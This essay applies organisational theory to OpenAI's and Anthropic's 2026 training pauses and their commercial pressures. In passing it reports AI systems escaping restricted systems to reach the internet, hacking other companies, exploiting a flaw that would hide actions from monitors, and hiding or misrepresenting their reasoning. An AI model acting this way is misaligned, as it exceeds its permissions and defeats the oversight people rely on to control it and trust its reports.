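OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the agents reached the live internet during these tests. Training resumed after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

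GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its six-week delay. These will make up for part of the lost time, UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. But it had launched two new models on 9 November, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

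Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, but the company had apparently decided on it earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the prospectus filed on 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a frontier model. So Anthropic chose the delay before it had the money from the share sale, though it already had plenty of cash.

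### Survival and growth

A company that mainly wants to survive and grow can be expected to slow down only if an outsider with leverage demands it or if continuing would endanger the company. OpenAI's pauses fit this reasonably well. Its models had attacked another company and then got around its network controls, and a business that sells AI agents has to be able to contain them. More than 15 states were investigating. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers' civil and criminal liability for damage would be "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. OpenAI denied that its August measures were simply a reaction to the attack (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)), but a company with no mission might have done much the same.

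Still, an incident doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Google disclosed in September, and only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. No comparable pause at Google has come to light, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). OpenAI's mission may explain the difference, but so may its much larger scandal.

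Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain without the mission. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. It had probably given up more earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that holding Claude Mythos back from February to June had likely lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this is the company's own estimate.

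Other motives probably contributed. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company had just found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its systems, so better protection made commercial sense. The delay also made its request for legislation more credible. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing next to product launches and fundraising. But Anthropic listed the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors, which makes it less likely that the delay was meant as publicity.

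Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence on whether it delayed training only to win light regulation. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that provision, and in a November essay Amodei called for a stricter law that left states free to go further. A company that wanted only light regulation would have had little reason to ask for a stricter law, but Anthropic may have changed its request because the draft leaked.

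On balance, the mission is a good explanation for part of Anthropic's delay but a much weaker one for OpenAI's pauses. Neither company clearly shows a commitment persisting, because their published promises don't seem to have required most of what they did. OpenAI's August pause came closest, since it concerned a threshold in the company's framework. But OpenAI called the original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Altman said that such frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). Anthropic delayed its next model months after giving up its general promise to pause,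 which shows that a company can make sacrifices for safety while keeping the right to stop.

A defender of resource dependence theory could add slack to the model, meaning resources beyond what a company needs to keep going. Leaders with plenty of slack can pursue their own aims. This explanation fits Anthropic, but OpenAI paused even though it had made a huge loss the year before. A constituency theorist could instead count the founders as members of the dominant coalition and treat the mission as one of its constraints. Either amendment is reasonable, but unless an analyst says beforehand how much growth the leaders will sacrifice, the amended model can fit any decision.

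### Two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic made two decisions in February 2026 that stakeholder pressure does not explain well. It kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons despite the Pentagon's ultimatum. It also dropped its general promise to pause, although nobody outside the company is known to have demanded that.

Someone relying on Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for obedience would probably have expected the opposite, with Anthropic giving up its military limits before its promise to pause. Anthropic knew exactly what the department wanted and could have complied by signing a contract. Refusing exposed it to losses that it estimated in the billions. The promise to pause had no such opponent.

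The comparison is useful because the same founders made both decisions within weeks of each other, with the same investors and similar finances. But the promises differed in several ways. A pause, for example, might have lasted years, so a resource dependence theorist could say that Anthropic's managers foresaw their backers' reaction and acted before being told to.

The constituencies model offers a more specific explanation, based on who defended each commitment. Many people vocally defended the military limits, including staff at rival companies and consumers who deleted ChatGPT, because the objection to autonomous weapons is easy to understand. The promise to pause was technical, and mostly specialists complained when it was dropped.

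A third difference is that refusing the Pentagon didn't slow Anthropic's next model, whereas a long pause would have. This explanation fits the company's stated reasons best, and it also fits Anthropic's decision in the autumn to accept a delay short enough to keep it near the front. On this reading, Anthropic resists outsiders most firmly when it can do so without losing its place at the frontier. Two decisions by one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and its managers may simply have cared more about surveillance and weapons than about pausing.

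### Preferences that the developer helped to form

Both models take stakeholders' preferences as given, but Anthropic partly chooses its stakeholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

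A safety commitment can attract the people who later defend it. Anthropic's warning to investors that its mission might cost them money has a similar effect, because those who object can invest elsewhere. If this selection works, an analyst who finds that staff protected a commitment may be measuring the founders' influence, since the founders hired people who agreed with them.

Developers can also influence people they didn't choose. Days after Amodei's September essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing". Microsoft supplies compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his post is some evidence that suppliers don't always want speed, though it committed Microsoft to nothing. President Trump wasn't persuaded and answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

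Selection is also incomplete. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted new training to stop. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, thinks attitudes among the people he knows at these companies began to shift in June, as they saw how persistent the newer models were (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). His account is anecdotal, but employees' views plausibly depend on what they see at work.

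An amended model would let promises and preferences influence each other over time. Christine Oliver's list of responses to pressure already includes changing what outsiders ask for. The amended model would predict that a developer that drops a promise gradually attracts people who care less about it. With Anthropic's permission, researchers could test this by comparing people who joined the company before and after February 2026.

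### What outsiders can see

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But there is no sign that anyone checks the 14-day wait, and Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

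It is also unclear how much that wait would slow capability research. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about 29% of the time before the next release. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would cover all of that time. Release dates are only a rough guide, since training ends earlier and not every model advances the frontier. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait.

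Even changes to published promises can be hard to spot. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. The main version history didn't flag the change to this commitment, though a linked comparison of the versions discussed it. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule and that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4.

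Outside evaluators have helped to a limited extent. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Mowshowitz thinks both companies are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because full access is hard to give while protecting their intellectual property.

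OpenAI said on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Those figures could show outsiders how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but not how safe they are. Some unreleased models also reportedly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, so even an evaluator with full access may miss problems the developer hasn't detected.

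A defender of either model could say that stakeholders respond to signals of what a company does. If so, we would expect developers to prefer visible sacrifices, such as a postponed release, to hidden ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't fit that prediction well if observing it is a sacrifice, because a company that wanted only the credit could get it by announcing the wait and then ignoring it.

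### Parties with several roles

The US government has been Anthropic's customer, its regulator and its opponent in court, so no single preference describes what it wants.

Google's interests as a shareholder and a rival could conflict over Anthropic's delay. In a rough hypothetical, the delay lowers Anthropic's value by 1% and moves 5% of its sales to Google for six weeks. Alphabet's stake, worth about $149 billion at the offering price, would fall by about $1.5 billion, while Google would gain roughly $470 million in sales, so Google should dislike the delay. If Anthropic's value fell by only 0.25%, the stake would lose about $370 million and Google might welcome the delay, depending on how much of the extra sales was profit.

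A sensible amendment, then, would be to work out each party's net interest in a particular decision instead of assigning it a fixed preference. Outsiders seldom have the information to do this, and even Google's own managers may disagree about the answer.

AI models create a stranger difficulty because a developer both sells them and uses them for research. METR attributed around 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. As models take over more of researchers' work, researchers should lose some of their leverage, including any they use to defend safety commitments. The company should also depend more on compute suppliers, since the models need chips to run. With the 14-day wait, Anthropic is rationing a resource that it produces itself, so a supplier's power over that resource can't explain the decision.

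### People with nothing to withhold

Someone who has never used Claude or ChatGPT could still die in a disaster that an AI model caused. That person counts for little or nothing under both resource dependence theory and the power-weighted version of the constituencies model.

Events in 2026 partly support that low weight. More than a hundred protesters gathered outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said the company wasn't a safe developer. After the Axios report in November, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees raising the alarm. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. There is no evidence that any of this caused a pause.

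But a mission gives the public's interests another way to affect decisions. If the people in control care about strangers, they can take those strangers' interests into account even though the strangers have nothing to offer or withhold. Neither model accounts for this unless the analyst adds the founders' concern for other people as a separate cause.

The public's influence is precarious because the public can't correct founders who misjudge its interests. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that the governance of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic still decided for themselves when to stop and resume training.

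Defenders of the models could reply that the public gains power when a stronger party acts for it, as California's attorney general did in suing OpenAI. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting regulators block dangerous training. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large developers to write the rules in their own favour. Those problems are serious, but the public currently relies on developers to restrain themselves, and it has even less power to correct developers than officials.

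### When the mission requires growth

A mission can also increase the dependence it was meant to resist. If a developer believes it can make AI safe only by building the most capable models, it needs capital and fast-growing sales to pay for enormous amounts of compute. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than it expected donors to give. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later argued that stopping the technology forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that releasing successively stronger models was the best way to learn to manage them. In November 2026 Amodei called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

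Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of compute commitments could follow from this belief as easily as from a desire for profit. Resource dependence theory then largely applies again, because it explains how such obligations limit a developer, even if the mission explains why the developer took them on.

Philip Selznick described a similar bargain in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor farming region. Private power companies opposed it, so it needed local allies, and it ran much of its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which became its political defenders. The colleges' views then spread within the agency. Its farm staff favoured prosperous farmers over poor ones, fought other federal agencies, and helped reverse a policy of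 keeping public land around the reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation reduces a threat by bringing outsiders into its decisions and gives up some control in return.

The Authority protected its electricity programme by making concessions on farming. Anthropic may similarly have given up its promise to pause in order to protect its position at the frontier. But Selznick had access to the Authority's staff and files and could trace how outsiders changed its policy. No public evidence links Anthropic's decision to a cloud company or an investor, and Karnofsky's account suggests that people inside the company reached it themselves.

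Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair studied the wider problem of mission drift in *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014). An organisation that sells things to support a social purpose may gradually put the selling first. Some social enterprises, such as lenders to the poor, have customers who are also the people they want to help. Others sell to one group to pay for helping another, and their managers may neglect the second group, which brings in no revenue, unless the board keeps watch.

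AI developers mostly sell to businesses and say they serve everyone, so they face the risk of neglect. Unlike in most social enterprises, the product that funds their mission is also the source of the danger. A charity shop, by contrast, doesn't make the people it supports poorer by selling more clothes. And if growth is part of the mission, a board can hardly treat the pursuit of growth as a sign of mission drift.

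A simple rule shows how a sincere developer might reason. It accepts a delay if:

*s > i × m*

Here *s* is the number of percentage points the delay takes off the risk of catastrophe, *m* is the number of months of lead the developer loses, and *i* is the number of points of risk it thinks each month of its lead removes. In this example, *i* is 0.5, an invented figure. The developer accepts a six-week delay that removes 1 point of risk, because by its estimate the lost lead adds only 0.75. It refuses a two-year pause that removes 5 points, because it thinks the lost lead adds 12. A limit on military use doesn't reduce its lead, so it keeps the limit if it thinks that does any good.

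These answers match what Anthropic did in 2026, but that proves nothing, because anyone can choose numbers afterwards to fit three decisions. The example is more useful for showing how much the answers depend on *i*. If *i* were 0.2, the developer would lose only 4.8 points from the two-year pause and would accept it. No outsider can measure *i*. The people who estimate it own shares in the company and have spent years believing that its success is good for the world, so they could set it too high even if they are honest.

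Developers could make this error easier to catch by saying in advance what would convince them to stop. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz notes that he didn't explain how the company would find out. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but it attached no numerical threshold to that statement. Anthropic has at least set a date. It says it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't given outsiders a way to judge whether that progress is sufficient.
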